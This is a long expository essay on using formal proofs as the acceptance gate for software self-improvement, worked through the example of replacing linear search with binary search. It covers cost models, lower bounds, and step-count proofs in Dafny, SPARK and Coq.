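# Verifying Software and Hardware Self-Improvement by Formal Proof, with Search Algorithms as the Example

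## The question and the search example

In computing, self-improvement means that a system replaces part of its own software or hardware with a version that serves its goals better. For example, a system might store a million customer records in order of account number and find one by linear search, which reads from the first record until it reaches the right number. Another component of the system, designed to look for better code, proposes binary search, which starts in the middle of the list and discards half of the remaining records at each step. The system now needs a way to decide whether to install the new code. It could time both versions on a thousand lookups, pass the proposal to a programmer, or require a formal proof and reject any change that lacks one. A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a program can check every step.

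Formal proof is the strictest of these requirements, and there is some reason to think it is the best one when a system can meet it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improving AI systems use to tell better from worse, with formal verifiers at the top and a system's unaided judgment of its own work at the bottom. It reports that demonstrated gains tend to follow that ranking. This pattern comes from a survey of the literature rather than an experiment, and another possible explanation is that proofs are available mainly for code and mathematics, where progress is easier to measure anyway.

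### Two ways to search a sorted list

The example uses the sorted list 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31 and 40. One comparison establishes whether a number in the list is smaller than, equal to or larger than the target. Linear search finds 31 in six comparisons, checking 3, 8, 12, 17, 25 and then 31. Binary search starts with the middle number, 17. Because the target is larger and the list is sorted, this comparison rules out 17 and the three numbers before it. Binary search then checks 31, the middle of the remaining three, and finds the target in two comparisons. If the target is 26, which is not in the list, simple linear search checks all seven numbers before reporting failure, while binary search checks only 17, 31 and 25.

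| Number sought | Comparisons, linear search | Comparisons, binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 |
| 31 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 | 7 | 3 |
| any number not in the list | 7 | 3 |

For the seven numbers in the list, linear search averages 4 comparisons and binary search about 2.4. But binary search needs three comparisons to find the number 3, which comes first in the list, while linear search needs only one.

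The gap widens as the list grows. Linear search can need n comparisons for a list of n numbers. Each comparison in binary search leaves at most half of the remaining numbers, so its worst case is log₂ n, rounded down, plus one, where log₂ n is the power to which one must raise 2 to get n. That gives 3 comparisons for seven numbers, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. Doubling the length of the list doubles the worst case of linear search but adds only one comparison to that of binary search.

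This is usually written in O notation. Linear search is O(n), which means that once the list is long enough, the number of comparisons stays below some fixed multiple of n. Binary search is O(log n), so its number of comparisons stays below some fixed multiple of the logarithm. Such a limit on growth is called an asymptotic bound, and it does not specify the multiple or how long the list must be. Since linear search needs n comparisons in its worst case, the bound on binary search means that binary search has the better worst case on every sufficiently long list. The bound does not determine whether seven records are enough, or seventy.

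### The gate and the loop

The acceptance gate is the procedure that decides whether the system installs a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function V(p, q), where p is the present program and q is the candidate to replace it. The function always finishes and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. A score J represents how good a program really is, so q is a strict improvement when J(q) > J(p). The gate is sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound, although the system then never improves. The gate computes V, but the goal is to increase J, which may be impossible for any program to compute.

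Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". In the search example, nobody has written J down, and a component that proposes binary search as "more efficient" has not yet named an evaluator.

A system's successor is the version that exists after a change. When each successor makes the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement. Many writers use the term more narrowly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines than itself, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the requirement that the system expand its capacity to improve, not merely its performance at tasks. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity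 via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, likewise requires a system that gets better at getting better. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says no such system exists yet.

By the narrower meanings, the switch to binary search probably does not qualify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable criterion: whether a change that the system keeps also changes how it produces the next one. If the component that writes proposals spends its time looking up code fragments in a sorted library, binary search will speed up its next proposal, though the proposal will be no cleverer. Gains of that sort can run out quickly. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program optimiser that someone runs on its own source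 code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. (The percentages are his illustration and not measurements.)

The Gödel machine, the most ambitious use of proof, also involves recursive self-improvement. It is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

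### What a proof adds to a test

Testing is the more familiar way to run a gate. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to rewrite the code that trains a small AI model so that it runs as fast as possible and still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The checks establish that the code behaved acceptably on the cases somebody thought to include, and any conclusion about other cases is extrapolation.

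Dijkstra (1970) showed in *Notes on Structured Programming* how little testing can cover. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

A lookup in a list of seven numbers has more possible inputs than a multiplier, though it looks much simpler. Lists of seven different 32-bit integers in rising order, each paired with every possible target, give more than 10⁷³ cases. Both search programs only compare the numbers with the target, so they can distinguish only fifteen situations. The target either equals one of the seven numbers or falls into one of the eight gaps before, between and after them. Fifteen trials therefore cover every case, provided that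 the programs do only make these comparisons. That premise comes from the text of the programs, and no number of trials could establish it. Dijkstra described this kind of reasoning as taking the structure of the mechanism into account, and he thought it the only hope of a convincing demonstration, for circuits as well as for programs.

Proving that a search works on lists of every length requires mathematical induction. Dijkstra gives an example he calls the Linear Search Theorem. A loop starts at the first item of a sequence and moves to the next as long as the current item lacks some property. Suppose that after n rounds the loop has moved n times and none of the items it has passed has the property. It goes another round only if the current item also lacks the property, so the same description holds after n + 1 rounds. The description is trivially true at the start, so it holds after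 every round. The loop therefore stops at the first item that has the property, provided such an item exists. If the loop searched for an account number that appears in no record, the theorem would not apply, and the loop would run past the end of the list.

Dijkstra admitted that the pomp and length of this proof infuriated him, given how obvious the program was. A formal proof is usually even longer because it spells out every inference, so it is checked by a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. Moser and colleagues supply their three theorems in a form that one such program, Lean, can check. Many proof checkers rely on a small trusted core, the kernel, to decide whether a proof is valid, so that errors elsewhere in the program cannot let a false proof through.

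The checker checks only whether the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the lookup, the specification might say that, given any sorted list and any target, the program returns a position where the target appears, or reports "absent" if there is none. Small omissions in a specification are dangerous. If this one required only that any returned position hold the target, a program that always reports "absent" would satisfy it. That program would have a valid proof, and it would beat binary search on every list because it makes no comparisons.

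### Kinds of improvement

Yampolskiy first divides improvements into gains in efficiency, which means solving the same problems faster or with fewer resources such as memory, and gains in the quality of the answers, which means a lower error rate or a closer approximation to the best solution. The proposal to use binary search concerns efficiency. Some efficiency gains reduce the resources needed by a constant factor without changing how fast they grow with the size of the input, as when a programmer cuts the time for each step of linear search by a third. Others move the task into a different complexity class, and Yampolskiy regards only these as fundamental. His example is P against NP (roughly, problems that a computer can solve quickly against problems whose solutions it can check quickly), a far coarser distinction than the one between linear and binary search. But the step from O(n)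 to O(log n) is similar in the way that matters, because no constant-factor speedup of linear search can match it on long enough lists. On short lists such a speedup may be enough, and Yampolskiy warns that the constants hidden by O notation can reverse which of two algorithms is faster in practice.

He also says that better hardware generally makes the system faster, but that the system needs new algorithms to become better at improving itself. Buying more memory of the same type does not count as recursive self-improvement, but engineering a faster type would. The search example supports part of this. In the worst case, linear search through a million records on a processor twice as fast takes as long as 500,000 comparisons on the old one, while binary search on the old processor needs only 20 comparisons.

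### Five claims in one

"This change is an improvement" sounds like a single claim. For binary search in place of linear search it contains at least five:

1. The new version gives the same answers as the old one.
2. It takes fewer steps.
3. It takes less time on the actual machine.
4. It serves the system's purpose better.
5. The successor is a trustworthy judge of the next change.

Each needs its own argument, because each can fail while everything above it in the list is true.

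Linear search and binary search do not always return the same answer. If the records are out of order, binary search can miss one that linear search would find. The two can also disagree on an ordered list that contains duplicates. In the list 3, 8, 17, 17, 25, 31, 40, a linear search for 17 returns the third position and a binary search returns the fourth. Both answers meet the specification above, which asks only for a position that holds the target. But if other code relies on getting the first of several matching records, replacing linear search with binary search breaks that code.

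The first row of the table already contains a counterexample to the claim about the number of steps. Anyone proving a claim about step counts must first define what counts as a step and which inputs matter. Fewer steps do not guarantee less time, since a step of one program may take the processor longer than a step of the other. According to *Binary search algorithm*, an article in the WikiJournal of Science, binary search is faster than linear search except for small arrays, so this advantage does not apply to a system whose lists are all small.

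Whether a new search algorithm is an improvement also depends on what the system is for. Binary search requires sorted records, and a system that adds records far more often than it looks them up may lose more time keeping them sorted than it saves on searches. Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that no change is strictly an improvement because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. He asks how one would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. His claim seems too strong for a single lookup routine, where deleting a redundant comparison has no downside except the effort of making the change. But he has a point about systems with many purposes, for which somebody has to decide how much each purpose matters before a proof can start.

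Trust in a successor can depend on a search algorithm. Suppose the gate is a proof checker that keeps its proven lemmas in a sorted list and looks up every lemma that a new proof cites. The lookup is then part of the gate. A faulty binary search that reports a missing lemma as present would let false proofs through, including proofs about later changes, and timing the lookups would not reveal the fault. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly separates the question of how a successor changes what the system accepts from the question of how reliably the system identifies improvements.

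Yampolskiy points out that a proof of correctness applies to particular source code and must be redone when the code changes, though he suspects that this is easier for a slight modification than for a wholly new program. Small chances of error also accumulate. Dijkstra noted that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p to the power N. The same arithmetic applies to a run of accepted changes. If a gate has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right about each change, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of being right about a thousand in a row.

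## Defining a more efficient search

To prove that binary search takes fewer steps than linear search, we first have to choose a cost model, which defines which operations count and how much weight each one has. This choice can affect which of two programs is considered more efficient. *Differential Cost Analysis with Simultaneous Potentials and Anti-potentials* (Žikelić, Bolignano and colleagues, 2022) adds a variable to the program that starts at zero and changes whenever the program performs an operation that counts. The variable can track running time, memory use or the number of objects the program creates.

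### What to count

The counts so far used three-way comparisons (smaller, equal or larger). A machine that can only answer yes or no may need two tests for each comparison, which raises the worst case of binary search on a million records from 20 comparisons to 40 tests. Another version of binary search tests only whether the middle record is smaller than the target. It halves the list until one record remains, then tests that record for equality, and it never needs more than 21 tests. Its worst case is better than the first version's if we count yes-or-no tests, but worse by one if we count three-way comparisons.

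Counting comparisons also leaves out the work of moving records and the memory used. To add a record to a sorted array of a million, a program can find the right place in about 20 comparisons, but it must then shift every later record along by one. That takes about 500,000 moves on average, none of which are counted. If the system also needs its records in order of arrival, it has to keep a second, sorted copy, and the comparison count doesn't include the memory that copy takes up.

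The definition must also specify whether to compare exact counts or asymptotic bounds. *Formalizing Algorithmic Bounds in the Query Model in EasyCrypt* (Stoughton, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves exact bounds, because an exact bound implies an asymptotic one, but not the reverse. Its bounds on sorting show that merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, needs at most 267,233 comparisons for 20,000 items, and that no comparison-based method can guarantee fewer than 256,909. Both figures grow as n log n, so merge sort is asymptotically optimal. There may still be a saving of up to 10,324 comparisons, or 4 per cent, but an acceptance gate that used only O notation could not detect it.

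### Which inputs

On a million records, binary search needs at most 20 comparisons, while linear search can need 1,000,000. If every lookup succeeds and every record is equally likely to be the target, binary search also has the better average, about 19 comparisons against 500,000. Calculating an average requires a probability for every possible lookup, while calculating a worst case requires only knowing which inputs are permitted.

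The measures can also conflict. Suppose that 90 per cent of lookups are for the same account. A program that checks for this account first, and runs binary search on the rest only if that fails, averages about 2.9 comparisons. Plain binary search may need 20 for that account every time. But the new program's worst case is 21, one more than that of plain binary search. An operator who pays for total computing time should probably accept the change, but one with a hard deadline for each lookup might have to refuse it.

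### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the system already uses binary search, but the only bound anyone has proved for it is a very loose one of 1,000,000 comparisons. A new proposal reads every thousandth record until it reaches or passes the target, then reads the records between the last two it read, and its author proves that it never needs more than 2,000 comparisons. A gate that compared the two proven bounds would replace a search that takes 20 comparisons with one that can take nearly 2,000.

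Proving that a new program is faster than an old one requires an upper bound on the new program's running time and a lower bound on the old program's. Comparing two upper bounds is not enough, because the old program's bound may be loose and the old program may still be the faster one. Silva, Barbosa and Florido (2022) point out in *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* that a logic for proving upper bounds on running time does not capture how tight those bounds are, and that tighter bounds often take more effort to prove.

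Žikelić and colleagues write the claim as

cost(new) − cost(old) ≤ t, for every permitted input.

If t is negative, the new program uses fewer resources than the old one on every input. They find a valid t by subtracting a lower bound on the old program's resource use from an upper bound on the new program's. They add that lower bounds can be hard to get, since most existing tools compute upper bounds.

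Even with both bounds, subtracting them can fail to prove an improvement. On a million records, binary search takes at most 20 comparisons and linear search takes at least 1, so binary search takes at most 19 more. *A Relational Logic for Higher-Order Programs* (2017) describes this method, the maximum number of steps of one program minus the minimum of the other, as a fallback that is always available. Here it gives t = 19, which proves no improvement because the two extremes come from different lookups. On the same lookup, linear search finds record number k in exactly k comparisons and binary search needs at most 20, so the difference is at most 20 − k, which is negative from the 21st record on. Binary search therefore takes fewer comparisons for at least 999,980 of the million records, and for every number that is not in the list.

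Žikelić and colleagues compute the two bounds together so that both apply to the same input. The upper bound comes from a potential function, which assigns to each state of the program a number at least as large as the remaining work. For binary search with m records left, log₂ m rounded down, plus one, is large enough because each comparison is one unit of work and lowers this number by at least 1. The lower bound comes from an anti-potential function, which assigns a number no larger than the remaining work. When linear search looks for a number that is not in the list, the count of unread records meets this condition, since it falls by exactly 1 with each comparison and ends at zero. In one of their examples, a programmer swaps two nested loops and doubles the work of the inner step. The method shows that the revision adds at most 10,000 units of work for arrays of up to 100 elements.

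Only one input is needed to prove that linear search can take 1,000,000 comparisons in the worst case. Searching for any number missing from the list takes that many.

### The cost of sorting first

If the records are not yet in order, the system must sort them first, which takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or 20 million for a million records. Each average lookup afterwards takes about 20 comparisons instead of 500,000. The change therefore pays for itself after about

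20,000,000 ÷ (500,000 − 20) ≈ 40 lookups.

A system that makes ten lookups and then discards the list would need about 5 million comparisons with linear search and 20 million with the supposedly faster method. For a thousand lookups, linear search would need 500 million comparisons and the other method about 20 million.

A better sorting method would hardly move the break-even point. By the bounds of Stoughton and colleagues, merge sort needs at most 19 million comparisons for a million records, and no comparison sort can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million, so the break-even point is 37 or 38 lookups. The pattern of lookups matters much more. If every lookup is for a missing number, linear search takes the full million comparisons each time and sorting breaks even after about 20 lookups. If the system only ever looks up the first few records, sorting never breaks even.

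There are also options between sorting everything and sorting nothing. Borodin, Guibas and colleagues (1981), in *Efficient Searching Using Partial Ordering*, considered dividing the records into several shorter lists, sorting each one and running binary search on them in turn. For a million records in lists of a thousand, the approximate costs are these:

| Preparation | Comparisons to prepare | Comparisons per average successful lookup | Cheapest for |
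|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500,000 | up to 18 lookups |
| 1,000 sorted lists of 1,000 records | 9 million | 5,000 | 19 to 2,000 lookups |
| One sorted list | 19 million | 19 | more than 2,000 lookups |

So a proof that full sorting beats linear search after 40 lookups does not make full sorting the best choice at 40 lookups.

Borodin and colleagues also proved a limit on such schemes. If P is the number of comparisons spent on preparation and S is the worst-case number per search, then P + n log₂ S must be at least about n log₂ n when n is large. Roughly, halving S requires another n comparisons of preparation. They count every comparison involving the target as part of the search, and require all preparation to be done before the search begins. They proved the limit only for the worst case, and conjectured that a similar one holds for the average case.

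Without preparation, a search of n records needs n comparisons in the worst case, so linear search is optimal for an unsorted list. The proof represents each record and the target as a dot, with a line between two dots whenever the program compares them. Suppose the target is missing and the program stops while some records have no chain of lines to the target. The target could then equal one of those records without contradicting any comparison result, so the program cannot safely report that it is absent. Connecting all n + 1 dots takes at least n lines, and therefore at least n comparisons.

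### Interpolation search

Binary search looks in the middle of the list whatever the target is. Somebody looking for "Adams" in a telephone directory opens it near the front, and interpolation search does the same by arithmetic. If the remaining records run from position a, which holds the number A, to position c, which holds C, a search for x next reads position

a + (c − a) × (x − A) ÷ (C − A),

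rounded to a whole number. In the list 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31, 40, a search for 31 gives 1 + 6 × 28 ÷ 37, or about 5.5, which rounds up to 6. The sixth number is 31, so interpolation search needs one comparison where binary search needs two. But it must also read the 3 and the 40 to do the arithmetic. If reads are the unit of cost, it loses by three to two.

On keys spread evenly at random, interpolation search takes on the order of log₂ log₂ n comparisons on average. For a million records, that expression is about 4.3, while binary search takes about 19 comparisons. Interpolation search can be far slower on other keys. The University of Waterloo's *Interpolation Search* explains that when values increase exponentially, searching for a number in the first half of the list takes time proportional to n. For example, in a search for 10,000 among the ten numbers 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000,000,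 the formula selects the first remaining number every time, because 10,000 is tiny compared with a billion. The search reads 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, as linear search would. Binary search never needs more than four comparisons on this list.

The proof of the log log bound therefore depends on an assumption about the data, which nobody can check by reading the program. In *Interpolation search for order statistics of a uniform distribution*, Kaas assumes that the records are random draws from a known continuous distribution. Account numbers issued in sequence might be spread almost evenly, while numbers that begin with a branch code would probably cluster. The paper also illustrates the risk of informal proofs, since it proves a bound that Itai and Perl had found but, according to Kaas, "incorrectly proved".

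A hybrid search can have both a good average and a good worst case. *Minmax-optimal list searching with $O(\log_2\log_2 n)$ average cost* (2021) presents a method that turns into binary search if its estimates keep failing. The method is meant to match the best possible worst case while keeping the log log average. Judged by the number of queries, it is a stronger candidate than either of the methods it combines, although each query involves more arithmetic.

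### The limit for comparison search

No program that learns about the target only through three-way comparisons can search a million sorted records in 19 comparisons instead of 20. The proof takes a few lines.

Since the target may be missing, the program can report a position only after a comparison with that record has come out equal. The first comparison can therefore find one record. If it comes out unequal, there are two possibilities, smaller or larger, and the program can choose a different record to check in each. The second comparison can thus find at most two more records, the third at most four more, and so on. With k comparisons the program can find at most

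1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1

different records. Nineteen comparisons cover 524,287 records, which is too few. Twenty cover 1,048,575. The same count shows that no such program can average fewer than about 18.95 comparisons when all the records are equally likely, and binary search achieves that figure too.

The online textbook OpenDSA also models a search as a tree of decisions. The model can ignore comparisons between two records because their order in a sorted list is already known.

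Stoughton and colleagues checked a version of the bound in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for reasoning about cryptographic games. In their proof, a search program plays against an adversary that invents the list as the game goes on. Whenever the program queries a record, the adversary picks a value that leaves as much of the list as possible in doubt. The theorem gives a minimum of log₂ n queries, rounded up, for all search programs, including those that make random choices. They also proved that binary search meets this bound exactly.

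Their first attempt proved a lower bound of only log₂ n rounded down, which is 19 for a million records. The theorem was true, but it did not rule out a 19-query search, which is impossible. They noticed that the bound was too low for lists of three, wrote a program to find the best strategies in small cases, and used the results to design a better adversary. The minimum also depends on the specification. They assume the target is in the list, so the minimum for eight records is 3, while a search that must also recognise missing numbers needs 4. For a million records, the minimum is 20 in both versions.

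A lower bound like this lets a system stop looking for certain improvements. If a program is claimed to search any sorted list of a million records in 19 comparisons, either the claim is false or the program does something the cost model leaves out.

### Hash tables and quantum search

Hash tables compute a storage position from the key itself, an operation that the model leaves out. For example, the earlier numbers 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31 and 40 can each be stored in one of ten cells according to their last digit. All seven last digits are different, so one probe (a look into one cell) finds any of the numbers. One probe also shows that 26 is missing, because cell 6 is empty. This method uses three extra cells, and its speed depends on the data. If the numbers were 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on, all of them would belong in cell 3, and the program would have to check them one by one.

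Yao (1981), in *Should Tables Be Sorted?*, examined whether hashing can beat the logarithmic limit. Hashing does well on average, but typical schemes need a number of probes proportional to n in the worst case. Yao proved that, if there are enough possible keys, no scheme in a broad class can guarantee fewer than log₂(n + 1) probes, rounded up. The class includes sorted tables, linked lists, search trees and all the common forms of hashing, so none of these beats a sorted table in the worst case.

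The sorted table is optimal only if there are enough possible keys. Suppose the only possible keys are 1, 2 and 3, and a table holds two of them. In sorted order, a search for 2 can take two probes. Yao instead stores the three possible pairs as (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The first cell then reveals the whole table, so one probe is always enough. With four possible keys, this trick no longer works and the sorted table is optimal.

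Yao also found that the limit can fail if the table has one extra cell. If this cell may hold any number in the key range, not just a key from the table, it can act as a directory that shows where to look next. Every search then takes two probes. The original proof requires at least 2 to the power 16n² possible keys. For a million records, each key would be at least 16 trillion bits long, and reading it would still count as one probe. Yao described the results as mainly of theoretical interest.

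The choice between counting probes and counting instructions matters for more ordinary keys. Suppose there are n² possible keys, which for a million records means account numbers of up to twelve digits. Yao reports a result with Tarjan that a table of size proportional to n can then be searched with a constant number of probes. *Tables should be sorted (on random access machines)* proves that searching a table of that size takes time on the order of log n in the worst case, so a sorted table with binary search is optimal. The two results are compatible because the first counts only visits to memory and ignores calculation, while the second counts instructions on a machine that can add, subtract and multiply but has no instruction for division, which many hash functions use.

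Different hardware can change the basic operation of a search. A quantum computer can query many positions of a list in superposition, and Ambainis, in *A better lower bound for quantum algorithms searching an ordered list*, notes that it can search an unordered list with a number of queries proportional to √n. For an ordered list, he proved that it can improve on log₂ n by at most a constant factor. Høyer and Neerbek, in *Bounds on quantum ordered searching*, raised the proven minimum for an ordered list of n elements to (ln n − 1)/π queries, while the best method then known took about 0.526 log₂ n. For a million records, the minimum is about 4 queries and that method takes about 10.5, so the limit of 20 does not apply to quantum queries.

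Quantum search would also change when sorting is worthwhile. If a quantum query took as much work as an ordinary comparison, and an unordered search needed about 1,000 queries, sorting the million records would save work only after some 20,000 lookups instead of 40.

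## Proving the number of steps

The counts so far came from reasoning about binary search as a method. A system that replaces its own code needs a count for one particular program, and a small slip in that program can undo the advantage of the method. Guéneau, Charguéraud and Pottier (2018), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, give an example. Their function looks for a target in the part of a sorted array a that starts at position i and ends just before position j, with positions numbered from zero:

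```
search(i, j):
    if j ≤ i, report "absent"
    k = i + (j − i) / 2, rounded down
    if target = a[k], return k
    if target < a[k], search(i, k)
    otherwise, search(i + 1, j)
```

The last line is wrong. A target larger than a[k] is also larger than everything before a[k], so the function should continue with search(k + 1, j). As written, it discards only one record instead of half of them.

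The function still returns the correct answers. It never discards the target, since a[i] is no larger than a[k], and it always stops, since each call works on a shorter range than the one before. A proof that it is correct and terminates therefore succeeds. In the list 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31, 40, a search for 40 reads 17, 25, 25, 31, 31 and 40, which takes six calls instead of three. In a list of a million records, finding the last one takes 999,999 calls, while the corrected function finds any record in at most 20. Tests can easily miss the fault too. A search for the first record takes only 20 calls, because it always continues to the left, where the code is correct.

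### Ghost counters and time credits

To prove a bound on the number of steps, we need a quantity that represents that number. One option is a ghost counter, a variable that exists only in the proof. The programmer adds 1 to it on each pass through a loop, and the compiler leaves it out of the program that runs. Žikelić and colleagues similarly add a variable to a program to track its resource use.

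Suppose t is such a counter in a correct binary search of n records, and m is the number of records that the search has not yet ruled out. Each pass leaves at most half of them, so the statement

2ᵗ × m ≤ n

is true at the start, when t = 0 and m = n, and remains true after every pass. A statement like this is a loop invariant. Another pass begins only if m is at least 1, in which case 2ᵗ ≤ n. That pass adds 1 to the counter, so 2ᵗ ≤ 2n when the loop finally stops. For a million records, t can be at most 20, because 2²¹ is more than two million.

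AdaCore's *Proving asymptotic time complexity bounds with SPARK* (2026) describes a proof of this kind in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. Its final assertion is 2ᵗ ≤ 2n + 1, where t is the number of passes and n is the number of records. Because t and n are whole numbers, this allows at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 passes, which is the worst case of binary search, so the bound is as tight as possible. The article treats it as a compromise because 2ᵗ ≤ n would have been simpler, but that bound is false for a list of one record, which needs one pass and would require 2 ≤ 1.

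Guéneau and colleagues use time credits instead. A time credit permits the code to take one step, which uses up the credit. A function's specification includes the number of credits its caller must supply. Credits can be divided but not copied in a proof, so if the proof succeeds with 61 credits, the function takes at most 61 counted steps. In their system, each function call and each pass through a loop uses one credit.

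A program can also save credits for later. Suppose a system appends records to an array and, whenever the array is full, copies everything into an array twice the size. A single append may then copy a million records. If every append comes with three credits, it can spend one on writing its own record and save two. By the time an array of a million is full, the half-million appends since the last copy have saved a million credits, enough for the next copy. Any run of k appends therefore takes at most 3k steps in total. This is called an amortised bound. A single append can still take more than three steps, so an operator with a deadline for each request could not rely on the bound.

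Credits also work for programs that use several processors at once. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) has separate credits for work, the total number of steps, and span, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. One of its examples merges two sorted lists in parallel, using binary search to decide where to split them. For two lists of a million records each, its formulas give at most 22 million units of work and a span of about 1,800, plus an allowance for the small pieces merged sequentially.

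### From the code to a logarithm

The proof by Guéneau and colleagues starts with an unknown function f(n), the number of credits that the corrected search needs for a range of n records. Each round costs up to three credits: one for calling the search function, and one for each of the two times it reads a[k], because reading an array element is also a function call in their code. Arithmetic is free. If the target is smaller than a[k], n/2 records remain, rounded down. If it is larger, n − n/2 − 1 remain, with the same rounding. The credits are sufficient if

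f(0) ≥ 1, and

f(n) ≥ 3 + max( f(n/2), f(n − n/2 − 1) ) for n ≥ 1.

A condition like this, which relates the cost for one size to the cost for smaller sizes, is a recurrence. The user doesn't have to write it in advance. As the user works through the program line by line in Coq, a proof assistant, the system builds the cost expression and leaves a blank wherever a cost is still unknown.

The next step is to guess the shape of a solution. For binary search, the natural guess is f(n) = a log₂ n + b for n ≥ 1, with f(0) = 1 and the logarithm rounded down. Substituting it into the recurrence turns one hard question about a function into a few easy ones about two numbers:

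- For n = 1, nothing remains after the first round, so b must be at least 3 + 1 = 4.
- For n ≥ 2, halving the range lowers the logarithm by exactly 1. The condition becomes a log₂ n + b ≥ 3 + a(log₂ n − 1) + b, which simplifies to a ≥ 3.
- The right-hand part is never larger than the left-hand part, so it needs no more credits as long as f never decreases. That requires a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1.

The values a = 3 and b = 4 satisfy all of these, so 3 log₂ n + 4 credits are enough. For a million records, that is 61. Fewer would not be enough, because a search for a number below every record takes 20 rounds of three credits each, plus one credit for a final call on an empty range.

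In the faulty program, n − 1 records remain when the target is larger than a[k]. The condition for that branch is

a log₂ n + b ≥ 3 + a log₂(n − 1) + b.

At n = 3, both logarithms round down to 1, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 3, which no choice of a and b can satisfy. Using unrounded logarithms doesn't help, because the difference between log₂ n and log₂(n − 1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a million records, a would have to be about 2.1 million, and longer lists would need a larger value.

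A failed attempt like this shows which line causes the trouble, but it doesn't prove that the program is slow, because the guess may have had the wrong form. A different guess shows that this program is slow. The function 3n + 1 satisfies the faulty program's recurrence, and a search for a number larger than every record uses exactly that many credits, or 3,000,001 for a million records.

### The price of a loose bound

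Morshtein, Ettinger and Tyszberowicz (2021), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Binary Search using Dafny*, use a ghost counter. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that finds many proofs on its own and relies on hints from the programmer for the rest. The counter t goes up by 1 on each pass through the loop. Because Dafny had difficulty relating the loop directly to a logarithm, they wrote a recursive function, TBS, that imitates the search and returns the number of passes still to come. Their loop invariant is

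t ≤ TBS(whole list) − TBS(remaining range).

Each pass adds 1 to t and reduces the number of remaining passes by 1. No passes remain at the end, so t is at most TBS(whole list). A separate lemma, proved by induction, shows that TBS is at most 2 log₂(n + 1) + 1, again with the logarithm rounded down.

For a million records this gives 39 passes, nearly twice the true maximum of 20. Morshtein and colleagues explain the factor of 2 by noting that the sum of the two ends of the range can be almost twice the length of the list. But the number of passes depends on the distance between the ends, not on their sum, and the bound holds without the factor. Dafny accepted the larger bound because it is also true, and a verifier doesn't reject a true bound for being looser than necessary.

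Waste matters when a system uses the bound to decide on a change. Linear search needs n passes in its worst case, and binary search needs fewer from n = 3 on. How much of this advantage a gate can recognise depends on which theorem it has:

| Proven bound on the loop passes of binary search | For a million records | Below linear search's worst case for every n from |
|---|---|---|
| 2ᵗ ≤ 2n + 1 (AdaCore) | 20 | 3 |
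| t ≤ 2 log₂(n + 1) + 1 (Morshtein and colleagues) | 39 | 8 |
| t ≤ 6 log₂ n, if n ≥ 2 (the same proof, simplified) | 114 | 25 |
| t is O(log n), constants not given | no figure | no figure |

The third bound comes from the last step of the Dafny proof, which replaces the formula with a plain multiple of log₂ n to match the definition of O notation. With the second bound, a gate could also accept binary search for lists of six, where the formula gives 5, but not for lists of seven, where it gives 7. A gate that rejects binary search for a list of five on this evidence may be sound, but it isn't complete. The program is faster and the proof is valid, but the bound in the theorem is too large to show the improvement.

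In *Modeling Asymptotic Complexity Using ACL2*, Young (2022) counted steps more finely. He defined a small programming language inside the theorem prover ACL2, with an interpreter that adds a step for every variable, constant and operation. When the target is in the list, his binary search takes exactly 25 + 26r steps, where r is the number of times it continues into a smaller range. For a million records, that is at most 519 steps. To express the bound as a multiple of the logarithm, he used a constant of 51, which raises the maximum to 1,020.

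The finer count made the proof harder. In an earlier draft, Young's program tested whether the target was smaller than the middle record before testing whether the two were equal. Continuing to the right then took more steps than continuing to the left, so the total depended on the order of the turns, not just their number. Swapping the two tests removed the problem without changing what the program does. He describes the approach as fragile and labour-intensive. Silva and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting the language. Their logic for proving exact step counts requires both branches of a conditional to take the same number of steps. A binary search that stops as soon as it finds the target would not meet that requirement.

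### What the counter leaves out

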